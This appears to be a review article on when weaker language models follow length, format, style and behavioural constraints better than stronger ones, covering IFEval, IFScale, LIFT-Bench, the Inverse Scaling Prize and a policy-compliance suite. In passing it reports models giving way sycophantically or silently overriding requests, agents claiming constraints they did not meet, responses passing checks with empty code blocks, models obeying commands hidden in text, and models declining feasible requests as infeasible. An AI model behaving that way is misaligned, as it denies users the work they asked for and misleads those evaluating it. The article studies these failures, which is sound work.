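# When less capable language models follow style and behaviour constraints better

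## What counts as complying, and what counts as more capable

An instruction to a large language model sets a task, such as explaining photosynthesis, and may also set how the model should answer, such as in fifty words, without commas, or in the voice of a pirate. A requirement about how to answer is a constraint, and compliance is the share of responses that meet it.

More capable models usually comply better, but researchers have measured exceptions. When asked for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", larger models are more likely than smaller ones to choose "fonder", as in the proverb. The example comes from Memo Trap, one of eleven tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which were collected through a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow.

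Whether a weaker model complies better depends on what counts as complying and what makes a model weaker. Researchers have defined both in several ways, and the choice of definition sometimes changes which model ranks higher.

### How a model comes to follow instructions

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. This stage does not reward following instructions. It produces a model that strongly favours some continuations of a sentence over others. The model's prior is this tendency before the current instruction has any effect. For example, after "Absence makes the heart grow", the prior favours "fonder".

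Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge responses, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Post-training also gives the model a default style, which is the length, layout and phrasing it uses when nobody asks for anything else. Openings such as "Sure, here it is:" and unrequested bullet points are part of this style.

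A reasoning model has had extra post-training to write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to do this. Developers either train the model on long worked solutions, often from a stronger reasoning model, or use reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer or good intermediate steps. Rewarding only the correct answer doesn't train the model to follow instructions such as avoiding commas or stopping at fifty words.

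### Kinds of constraint

Constraints on length, format and wording are the easiest to define. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test with 25 types of these constraints. They include a length of 450 to 500 words, output entirely in JSON (a machine-readable data format), a ban on commas, and a keyword that must appear a set number of times.

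Style constraints are vaguer. People will disagree, for example, about whether a response meets the constraint *Write with a funny tone*. The boundary between style and content is also unclear. *EIFBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of complex instructions, has a separate category for style but also lists tone under content.

A persona constraint requires the model to adopt a character or role, and it can conflict with other kinds of constraint. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) kept the format and length rules identical in prompts with and without a persona. Adding the persona mainly hurt compliance with rules that compete with the expert, explanatory writing a role encourages, and did not damage format-following in general. The model also has to maintain the persona, and a change in character or voice over a conversation is called persona drift.

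Behavioural rules limit what the model may do. For example, one of the contest tasks tells the model to capitalise some sentences without following any command inside them. A model can break such rules through sycophancy, which means giving way to what the user seems to want or believe at the expense of accuracy or a standing instruction. It can also break them through a silent override, which means changing what the user asked for without mentioning it.

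Compliance is narrower than controllability, which is how far a user or developer can change a model's behaviour by instructing it. A model can comply by accident. For example, one IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and asks for an answer in fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives a name, a place and a year, and would almost certainly have been that short without the limit. Measuring control requires comparing the model's behaviour with and without the instruction. Most benchmarks report only the behaviour with the instruction, so a model whose default style happens to suit the constraints will look more controllable than it is.

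### Ways of checking

A program can easily check a word count or a missing comma, and it gives the same result every time. But it can also fail a response over a trivial difference. If the instruction is to end an email with a given postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, a plain text match fails it. Zhou and colleagues therefore score IFEval twice. The strict score checks the response as written. The loose score checks eight versions, made by removing asterisks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these, and passes the response if any version passes. GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one. The loose score can also be wrong, since a response that is too long may pass once its first line is removed.

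A larger difficulty is that compliance depends on how the constraint is phrased. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models the same short tasks with the same exact word count and varied only how they stated the count. Across eleven models, compliance was 49.5% with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". With "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the pairs of models with a clear order swapped places. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth and the lower-tier Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead, so a weaker model complied better under this phrasing but not under the plain one. Rewording does not always favour the weaker model. Under the "avoid" wording, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, dropped from sixth to last.

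Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a response follows constraints on tone, meaning or business rules. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), programs check format, vocabulary and syntax, and GPT-4o-mini scores the rest from 1 to 10. On 250 responses, the judge's agreement with human annotation was 0.82, compared with 0.94 between the two humans. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code, the judge matched the human consensus on 89.4% of 480 items. Of the disagreements, 41.2% concerned requirements that the agent had only partly met, which the judge tended to pass. In another 19.4%, the agent had acknowledged a constraint in its final report without acting on it, and the judge was somewhat more lenient than the humans. That leniency could inflate the scores of a model that writes persuasive reports, but the overall order changed little,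 with a correlation of 0.96 between rankings from the human labels and from the judge.

Human checking remains the standard for the other two methods. It is slow and expensive, and different annotators may apply different standards.

The original Memo Trap used none of these checks. McKenzie and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "heavy" and "fonder" and counted the more likely ending as the answer. A preference between two endings is not quite the same as a written response. But in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model generate text on the task. The memorised ending appeared alone in about 67% of cases, and the requested one alone in about 30%.

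### Scoring several constraints at once

Real prompts often carry more than one constraint, and there are two common ways to add up the results. Hard accuracy is the share of prompts in which the response meets every constraint. Soft accuracy is the average share of constraints met per prompt. For a single response to a prompt with n constraints, let I(C) be 1 if the response meets constraint C and 0 if it does not. Then:

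- hard accuracy = I(C₁) × I(C₂) × … × I(Cₙ)
- soft accuracy = [I(C₁) + I(C₂) + … + I(Cₙ)] ÷ n

Suppose a response must have fewer than 100 words, be all lowercase and contain no commas. A response with 80 lowercase words and two commas meets the first two constraints but not the third. Its hard accuracy is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 and its soft accuracy is 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67. Fu and colleagues use both metrics in MathIF, their benchmark of mathematics problems with added constraints.

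Hard accuracy falls further below soft accuracy as the number of constraints grows. A model that meets each of ten independent constraints 90% of the time meets all ten only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. A model that meets each one 95% of the time meets all ten about 60% of the time. The two models differ by five points on soft accuracy but by 25 points on hard accuracy.

Independence is an assumption, but a fair one on the available evidence. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on up to twelve constraints at a time, all checked by program. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was only 0.07. The clearest exceptions had an obvious mechanical cause: a response with the wrong number of sentences fails every rule that depends on the sentence count. With eight constraints, the models met any single one about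 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. (Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%. The pooled figure is probably higher mainly because it averages very unequal models, a few of which account for most of the complete successes.)

Which model appears to comply better can depend on the metric a study reports. In the same results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro met all the constraints in 39.4% of prompts, compared with 24.1% for the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but Flash-Lite met more of the individual constraints, 56.6% to Pro's 42.1%. The reversal is weak evidence because of how the test was scored. Models were asked to put their answers between markers, and when they didn't, the program scored the whole output, including the working. Pro used the markers only 47% of the time, so it may well have failed constraints that its actual answers met.

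### Five meanings of "more capable"

Capability means general ability at tasks, and developers can raise it in different ways. The simplest measure is size, the number of parameters. Another is pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute depends on the amount of training text as well as on size. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists two Google DeepMind models that show the difference. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, four times as many as Chinchilla's 70 billion, yet each took roughly 550 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. McKenzie and colleagues use "larger" to mean trained with more compute, because compute predicts performance better than parameter count does, but they warn that comparisons by compute across model families can mislead.

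Post-training can make a model more capable without changing its size or pretraining. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises the International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. The contest is older evidence, and most of its models had only pretraining, so their results are better evidence about text predictors than about assistants. The models were also small by present standards. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* puts the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over 170 times Chinchilla's.

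A fourth way to get more out of a model is to let it reason for longer, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, ran nine of the contest tasks on three reasoning models and found that accuracy mostly stayed flat or rose as the traces grew. One exception was Memo Trap, on which Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning, though o3 and o4-mini improved. The researchers then built new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. When asked how many fruits "an apple and an orange" make, with irrelevant probabilities mixed into the question, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% correct to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. So more reasoning need not hurt performance on tasks where more pretraining does, and it can cause errors on tasks that are trivial without it.

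Finally, "more capable" may just mean newer. A new generation usually changes several of the other four at once, and outsiders seldom know in what proportions. Vasileva's figures show that a new generation can make a much larger difference than size. Llama 3.1 met every constraint in 11.6% of prompts with 70 billion parameters and in 12.4% with 405 billion. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 31.6% of prompts, and Opus 4.7 in 49.6%.

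A finding that "stronger models comply less" is of little use until we know what made them stronger, because each proposed cause of non-compliance is tied to a particular kind of capability. If the cause is a strong prior, more pretraining could make the problem worse and better post-training could fix it. If an instruction loses its effect after a long reasoning trace, model size may hardly matter.

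### Three shapes of curve

Researchers who test a series of models usually plot performance against model size or training compute. On most tasks, performance rises with scale. In inverse scaling, it falls. In U-shaped scaling, it falls and then rises again, and in inverted-U scaling, it rises and then falls.

The shape of the scaling curve depends on the size of the largest model tested. Wei and colleagues took the eleven contest tasks, which had all shown inverse scaling, and ran them on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the compute of any model in the contest. Four of the tasks still showed inverse scaling, six became U-shaped and one rose throughout. Their tentative explanation, which they did not test, is that such tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easier one and so get the answer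 wrong, and large models ignore it. On several tasks the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest, so a U-shape does not mean that the models have recovered.

The task with commands hidden in sentences showed the opposite pattern. Models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP as they learned to copy or capitalise the text they were given, then got worse because the larger ones began to carry out the hidden commands. Someone who tested models only up to that point would have predicted steady improvement.

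Chance can also cause a dip in performance as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small models were trained repeatedly on a counting task, average performance fell and then rose as the models got wider. Among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, performance improved steadily with width, and the dip came from a change in how many runs succeeded. Developers of large models rarely train the same size more than once, so a dip at a single size, or a single small model that beats a larger one in its family, may be partly luck.

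## The usual pattern: more capable models comply better

On most tests of constraint-following, models rank in roughly the order of their general ability. Larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same developer, and reasoning models usually beat those that answer directly. Chance or a quirk of scoring can easily make a weaker model look like an exception.

Older tests no longer separate the strongest models. Dong, Zhang and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that advanced models score close to the maximum on IFEval, whose prompts rarely contain more than three constraints. Researchers have since made the tests harder, mostly by adding constraints.

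### Hundreds of keywords in one report

The best-known test of this kind is IFScale. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report containing every word on a list. The lists ranged from 10 to 500 words in steps of 10. A program checked each report for exact matches, so "accountable" did not satisfy a request for "accountability". The researchers tested 20 models from seven providers, with five runs at each list length.

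The best model included 68% of the words when the list had 500. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, both reasoning models, were nearly perfect on lists of up to 150 words or more, then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily as the lists grew. Smaller models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped steeply almost at once and levelled off at between 7% and 15%.

Newer models did not always include more of the required words. When required to include 500 words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 52.7% of them, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included 44.6% and 42.9%.

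IFScale also measures writing ability, however. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) points out that the task would be trivial if a model could simply list the words. Jaroslawicz and colleagues rejected such lists and asked for a new report, so the model had to fit all the keywords into a coherent text. A better writer will therefore score higher even if it is no better at following instructions. Scores also depend on how much a model is willing to write. With 500 keywords, o3 produced only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword, and its reports became less coherent.

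In May 2026, Arize repeated the test on newer models and described the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). The post advertises Arize's software for monitoring and testing AI agents, but the company has published its code and data. It first reran three of the original models. Their curves had the same shape as before, differing by under 3 points for short lists and about 10 points at 500 words.

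The new models included all 500 words. Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits, and it puts the new ceiling at close to 2,000 instructions, compared with 200 to 300 a year earlier. That figure is rough because the models differed widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. The exact limits are uncertain because Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rise from 68% to 100% at 500 words is much better evidence of progress, because the prompt and vocabulary had not changed.

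On the longest lists, some failures had little to do with losing track of words. Claude Opus 4.7 returned refusals, which Arize attributes to a safety filter triggered by certain word combinations. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway with a message that a coherent report with so many required terms was impractical.

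A model that can include up to 2,000 keywords also can't necessarily obey 2,000 rules of other kinds. Kutomanov's review of the field describes an experiment in which Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules and used a program to check every rule. By 80 rules, almost every answer from each model broke at least one. The two results are compatible because Arize measured the share of keywords included, while Eliav counted answers that followed every rule. A model that follows each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time will follow all of them in fewer than 2% of its answers.

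Kutomanov's test uses meaningless text to avoid the problem of coherence. Each rule requires replacing one word with another, so no rule makes another harder to satisfy. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 of these rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly. Kutomanov has tested only this model, so the method does not yet show how the limit changes with capability.

### Constraints spread over a document

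Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) test overload differently in *LIFT*. In their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, a model has to write a document on a given topic with a given outline, and each constraint applies to one section. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Programs check language, capitalisation and word counts, and a language model judges the content.

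This design can add constraints elsewhere in the document without changing the number that apply to a given section. If the section's score still falls, the distant constraints are interfering with the local ones. With each step up through the benchmark's four levels of density, a section's score fell by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, a small model, 1.5% for GPT-5.5, and 0.4% for Kimi K3, one of the strongest models with published weights. Over the three steps, GPT-5 nano therefore lost about 16% and Kimi K3 about 1%.

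Three Claude models, from the small Haiku to the large Opus, show the same pattern within one family.

| Model | Loss per step of density | Score, constraints tied to sections | Score, constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5.5% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.4% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 0.72 | 0.59 |
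| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The last column, which covers prompts with no outline, follows the pattern less closely. Every constraint in these prompts applies to the whole document, as in IFEval. GPT-5 nano tied with GPT-5.5 on them, although it was far behind on the others. The judge's leniency may hide some of the difference. In a check against human labels, the judge accepted 292 of 305 items when it had to read whole documents, while the human annotators accepted 227. It did better when it saw only the relevant passage.

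LIFT-Bench includes four pairs of successive models from the same line, and the newer model has the lower overall average in all four. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76, five points below Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4 nano scored lower than GPT-5 nano, and GLM-5.3 scored lower than GLM-5.2. Most of each drop came from the prompts with whole-document constraints. On this benchmark, a model's tier predicts compliance better than its release date does.

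The GLM pair is the most informative because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its post-training. Both scored 0.86 when constraints were tied to sections, but on the whole-document prompts GLM-5.3 scored 0.60 and GLM-5.2 scored 0.78. That 18-point gap is much too large to be sampling error, and the extra post-training probably explains it.

Most other comparisons fit this pattern. Jia et al. (2026), in *One Battle After Another*, tested constraints over long conversations and found that GPT-5 kept following them best, Gemini 3 Pro came second, and the other models lagged behind. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025) tested compliance with word limits. At the hardest limit, about 27 words, three reasoning models scored 27.5% higher than a group of models built for efficiency.

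### Failing and declining

The broadest comparison is Vasileva's test of 15 models on 36 types of constraint. GPT-5.5 did best at every number of constraints, meeting 98.4% of them when given one at a time and 53.0% when given twelve at once. Llama 3.1 70B met 56.2% and 36.3%, respectively. GPT-5.5 also met every constraint in at least half of its responses when given up to six at once, while 12 of the 15 models had fallen below half by three constraints.

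The results for one constraint show how misleading a count of failures can be. It required the model to avoid a given letter throughout the response. All the models received the same prompts, and the program that generated them had rejected combinations that no response could satisfy. Vasileva sorted the 5,267 failures by what the model had actually done:

| Model | Failures | Attempted the text but used the letter | Declined as infeasible | Other |
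|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 50 | 443 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 34 | 397 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 146 | 72 | 28 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 144 | 56 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 76 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 485 | 485 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 has slightly more failures than Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama attempted the text every time and used the forbidden letter, while GPT-5.2 usually replied that the request was infeasible. The program marked these replies as failures because they contained the letter. Most of the failures under "Other" similarly occurred because the model used the letter while restating the rule.

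The user gets no usable text in either case, but the failures have different causes. Llama apparently could not keep the letter out. GPT-5.2 may have been able to, but the prompts it declined were possibly the hardest ones, so the table can't show how often it would have succeeded if it had tried. Vasileva attributes the refusals to post-training. Across all the constraints, refusals made up about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on achievable prompts, compared with 17% for GPT-5.5 and under 1% for the Llama models. GPT-5.5, the newest of the three GPT models, was thus better at telling hard requests from impossible ones.

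Contrary to the usual pattern, the lighter Gemini model, Flash-Lite, failed much less often than Pro. This may be because Pro's responses lacked answer markers, which also distorted its overall scores. Without the markers, Pro's working may have been checked along with its answer, and the working could easily contain the forbidden letter.

### What a real exception needs

A weaker model can outscore a stronger one for many reasons other than capability making models harder to instruct. Evidence of a real exception to the usual pattern has to rule out the most common ones.

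The two models should belong to one family, or the comparison can mislead. For example, *CIFE* (2025), a benchmark for constraints on computer code, concludes that size alone does not reliably predict compliance, partly because o3-mini, at about 3.8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o, at about 175 billion. OpenAI has not published either model's size. Even if both figures are right, o3-mini is a reasoning model from a later generation, so the comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of size.

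The models being compared should also have had the same post-training. Kutomanov's review gives an early example of how much this matters. In 2022, people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, but not GPT-3, so few people would take this result as evidence that larger models are harder to control. This condition is difficult to meet with commercial models because developers rarely disclose whether two sizes had the same training.

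Researchers should choose the models and constraints before they see the results. Vasileva's 15 models form 105 pairs, which gives 3,780 comparisons across 36 constraints. Even if all the models were equally good at following every constraint, about 190 of these comparisons would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so anyone who searches a large table for a small model that beats a large one will probably find several. The inverse scaling contest has a related limitation because McKenzie and colleagues collected tasks on which larger models did worse. The contest shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

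The check should be objective and fair to both models. Checking responses with a program avoids a judge's biases, but the program's settings can still favour one model. When Vasileva raised the output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second, because it had been using up the lower limit on its reasoning. A program can also accept a response that meets the wording of a constraint but not its purpose. Of the responses that passed a requirement to include code blocks, 82.4% contained empty ones. The share was 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

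Comparisons should use enough samples and more than one wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led its successors on IFScale by 8 to 10 points at 500 words. Arize's rerun differed from the original by about 10 points for the same models at the same length, so that lead could easily be noise. Wording adds more uncertainty. Dong and colleagues gave models several close variants of each IFEval task and credited a model only if it handled all of them. According to Kutomanov's summary, scores fell by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most consistent model, and by as much as 61.8% for others.

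Finally, the weaker model has to be following the instruction rather than complying by accident. A model may ignore a command hidden in a text because it can't carry the command out, which would explain why medium-sized models did best on that task in the contest. Training can also produce empty compliance. When Goldstein and colleagues rewarded a small model for meeting constraints, its typical answer shrank from 114 words to 18. Researchers can guard against this by comparing responses with and without the constraint, and by also scoring how well the model does the task. In LIFT-Bench, most of the score depends on whether the document covers what the user asked for.

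### A reversal that may be chance

*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) offers a good test case for these conditions. Its Behavioral Misalignment Metric Suite turns published policies into test prompts. One such policy is Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. For each rule, the suite generates a direct request, a request embedded in a scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. Another model judges the responses. A rule counts as hard if its source uses words such as "must" or "shall".

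Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to comply better with the Constitution's hard rules than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model from the same family and generation. Haiku committed no violations in 88 prompts, while Sonnet committed three in 87 (3.4%). Sonnet broke 9.1% of the rules at least once.

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this result. It takes the total number of violations as given and asks how likely they would be to fall this unevenly if the two models were equally compliant. There were three violations in 175 prompts, 87 of which went to Sonnet. The probability that all three would fall to Sonnet is

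(87 ÷ 175) × (86 ÷ 174) × (85 ÷ 173) ≈ 0.12.

This is also the two-sided p-value under the test's usual rule, which adds only outcomes no more likely than the one observed. The opposite outcome, in which Haiku commits all three violations, has a probability of 0.125, just high enough for the rule to exclude it. By convention, researchers look for a p-value below 0.05. If two equally compliant models had three violations between them, one of them would have all three about a quarter of the time.

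Even a p-value of 0.12 overstates the evidence, because the test treats the prompts as independent, while a model that misreads a rule may fail several of the prompts about it. At four prompts per rule, the 88 prompts cover 22 rules, and 9.1% of 22 is two. Comparing two broken rules out of 22 with none out of 22 gives a p-value of about 0.49.

The gap also depends on the judge. Rhodes and Singer had two other models rescore a sample of 27 responses from each Claude model. Google's judge found no violations by either, while OpenAI's judge found violations in one of Haiku's responses (3.7%) and two of Sonnet's (7.4%). The scoring may also be biased against careful answers. The suite sometimes dropped exceptions when it extracted rules from the policies, so a model that correctly applied an exception could be marked as violating the rule. On the hard rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, the two Claude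 models were almost level, at 19.5% and 19.1%.

The test was small enough that it could miss a real difference between Haiku and Sonnet, so these results don't prove that the two are equally compliant. With equal sample sizes, if one model had no violations, the other would need at least six for the p-value to fall below 0.05. At Sonnet's rate of 3.4%, six violations would take about 174 independent prompts per model, twice as many as Rhodes and Singer used.

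Their data contain one difference between models of the same family that is unlikely to be due to chance, and it follows the usual pattern. On the 206 rules both models were tested on, GPT-5.5 scored 0.090 higher than the much older GPT-4o on a compliance scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.137).

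## Learned expectations that outweigh the instruction

The best-studied exceptions to the usual pattern involve instructions that contradict what a model has learned to expect. More pretraining makes a model better at predicting ordinary text, including the ends of proverbs and the correct spelling of words. This skill interferes when an instruction asks for a different ending or a misspelling, so a larger model can comply less than a smaller one, even if it follows instructions better in general.

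### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Much of the evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the 2022 contest that produced Memo Trap. Each entry included at least 300 test items on which the entrants expected models to get worse with scale, along with results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. McKenzie and colleagues then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a task that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3 was unlikely to win. The models' training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP.

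The contest received 99 entries, and 11 of them won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no second prizes and no $100,000 grand prize. Many of the tasks showed inverse scaling, but none showed convincingly that the failure would have serious consequences in real use.

The organisers also had people answer a sample of items from each winning task. Without this check, an entrant could produce inverse scaling by marking correct answers as wrong. In four of the winning tasks, the model has to follow an instruction that conflicts with a familiar phrase, spelling, meaning or pattern. People gave the intended answer to every sampled item in all four.

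All four tasks count the more probable of two answers as the model's choice, so random guessing scores 50%.

### Typos, proverbs, redefinitions and broken patterns

In the Resisting Correction task, the model is instructed to repeat its input and shown examples of sentences repeated exactly. The final sentence contains something unusual, such as the typo in "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The model has already copied everything up to "follow" and must choose between "prios" and "priors" as the next word. Small models usually copied the typo, while larger ones corrected it more often. The largest models in some families regained part of the lost performance, but Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model did better than its smallest.

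Accuracy on this task fell more steeply in Anthropic's series of models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and in a GPT-3 series that OpenAI had trained further on outputs that people rated highly. This is surprising, since such post-training should make models better at following instructions. People may prefer correctly spelled text, in which case training on their ratings would strengthen the prior. The prompt format may also have contributed, because Anthropic had trained its models on dialogues but the contest gave them plain text.

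Accuracy declined most consistently on Memo Trap, the task with the altered proverb, falling steadily with scale in most model families. It rose slightly among the largest models in Google's PaLM family and Meta's OPT family, but both families started above 50% and ended below it. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Because the curves were so similar, McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the effect does not depend on a particular training corpus. They also note that the scoring might mark a model wrong for preferring "fonder" even if it would go on to write a longer ending that finishes with "heavy". This probably explains few of the failures, because when Lou and colleagues let the Llama model write freely, it produced the memorised ending alone about two-thirds of the time.

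Redefine changes the meaning of a familiar symbol or word. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. Another says to treat numbers as text, without calculating anything, and asks for the first digit of 998+109. The answer is 9, although the sum begins with 1. The curves were noisier than those for Memo Trap, but in every family the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest model in each family scored above 50%, while in more than half the families the largest scored 50% or lower.

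In Pattern Match Suppression, the instruction is to generate a sequence that alternates between two symbols "but ending unexpectedly". After A, B, A, B, A, the correct continuation is another A, but nearly every model chose B nearly every time. The smallest models in most families were occasionally right, and the only larger models to score above zero were GPT-4 and the GPT-3 series with post-training. Post-training, which was associated with worse results on Resisting Correction, may therefore have helped here. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the word "unexpectedly" is vague, but people had no trouble with it.

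The small models' advantage has different possible explanations on these tasks. On Pattern Match Suppression, they may have done slightly better only because they were worse at detecting the pattern. On Memo Trap, the smallest PaLM model scored 54.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it was hardly following the instruction. A small model could also choose 4 as the first digit of π because "462" appears a few words earlier. Resisting Correction is the best candidate for real instruction following, since the smallest PaLM model copied the unusual text 92.6% of the time. Even there, the model might have copied the typo without the instruction, because copying recent text is among the simplest things a language model learns to do and the prompt contains examples of it.

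### Two opposing pulls

A simple model shows how larger models could get better at following instructions and still comply less. When there are two possible answers, let p be the probability of the one that the instruction asks for. The log-odds of compliance, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], are zero when both answers are equally likely and positive when the requested one is more likely. Suppose that the instruction pushes the log-odds up and the prior pushes them down:

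log-odds of compliance = instruction pull − prior pull

The probability of compliance is then

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(instruction pull − prior pull)).

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Model | Instruction pull | Prior pull | Difference | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Medium | 5 | 6 | −1 | 27% |
| Large | 9 | 7 | 2 | 88% |

From the small model to the medium one, the instruction pull rises by 2 but the prior pull rises by 4, so compliance falls from 73% to 27%. From the medium model to the large one, the instruction pull grows faster than the prior pull, and compliance recovers. Compliance follows a U-shaped curve even though both pulls increase throughout, because its direction depends on which pull grows faster.

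The pull of learned expectations probably grows with model size, at least for memorised text. McKenzie and colleagues cite experiments in which models ten times larger memorised roughly 19% more of their training data. The pull of the instruction should usually grow too, since larger models generally follow instructions better. We can't predict from this which pull will grow faster on a given task.

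Running the same prompt with and without the instruction separates the two pulls. The log-odds without the instruction give the prior pull, and the change when the instruction is added gives the instruction pull. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) made this comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, using a newer task similar to Redefine. They told the model to interpret one word as another, for all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words, and then had it complete a sentence.

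Suppose the model is told to treat "letter" as meaning "mouse", and then has to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over many such word pairs, the ordinary word (here "mouse") had a probability of 18% without the instruction, and the substitute (here "letter") had about 0%. With the instruction, the ordinary word fell to 2% and the substitute rose to 59%. If "about 0%" means less than 0.5%, the prior odds were at least 36 to 1 for the ordinary word, a pull of at least 3.6 in log-odds. With the instruction, the odds were about 30 to 1 for the substitute, or 3.4 in log-odds. The instruction pull was therefore about 7 or more (3.6 + 3.4). This estimate is rough because it is calculated from averages.

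After the redefinition, a single ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" could make "mouse" the more likely completion again. Without the redefinition, the added sentences barely changed the completions. Goworek and Dubossarsky therefore argue that the model combines the sentence with the instruction rather than processing each independently. If so, their separate effects can't simply be added together. However, the reported percentages can't show whether this is right, because when "letter" already has a probability near zero, even a strong additional effect in favour of "mouse" barely changes them. Comparing the log-odds for each condition would be a better test.

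### The results on PaLM

Wei and colleagues used the contest's original prompts for the PaLM results in which six of the eleven tasks became U-shaped and four still showed inverse scaling. They also tried adding an example to the prompt, either with only the answer or with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the four tasks above.

| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
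|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Original | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| | One added example | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| | Example with reasoning | 0.8 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| Memo Trap | Original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| | One added example | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| | Example with reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Redefine | Original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
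| | One added example | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
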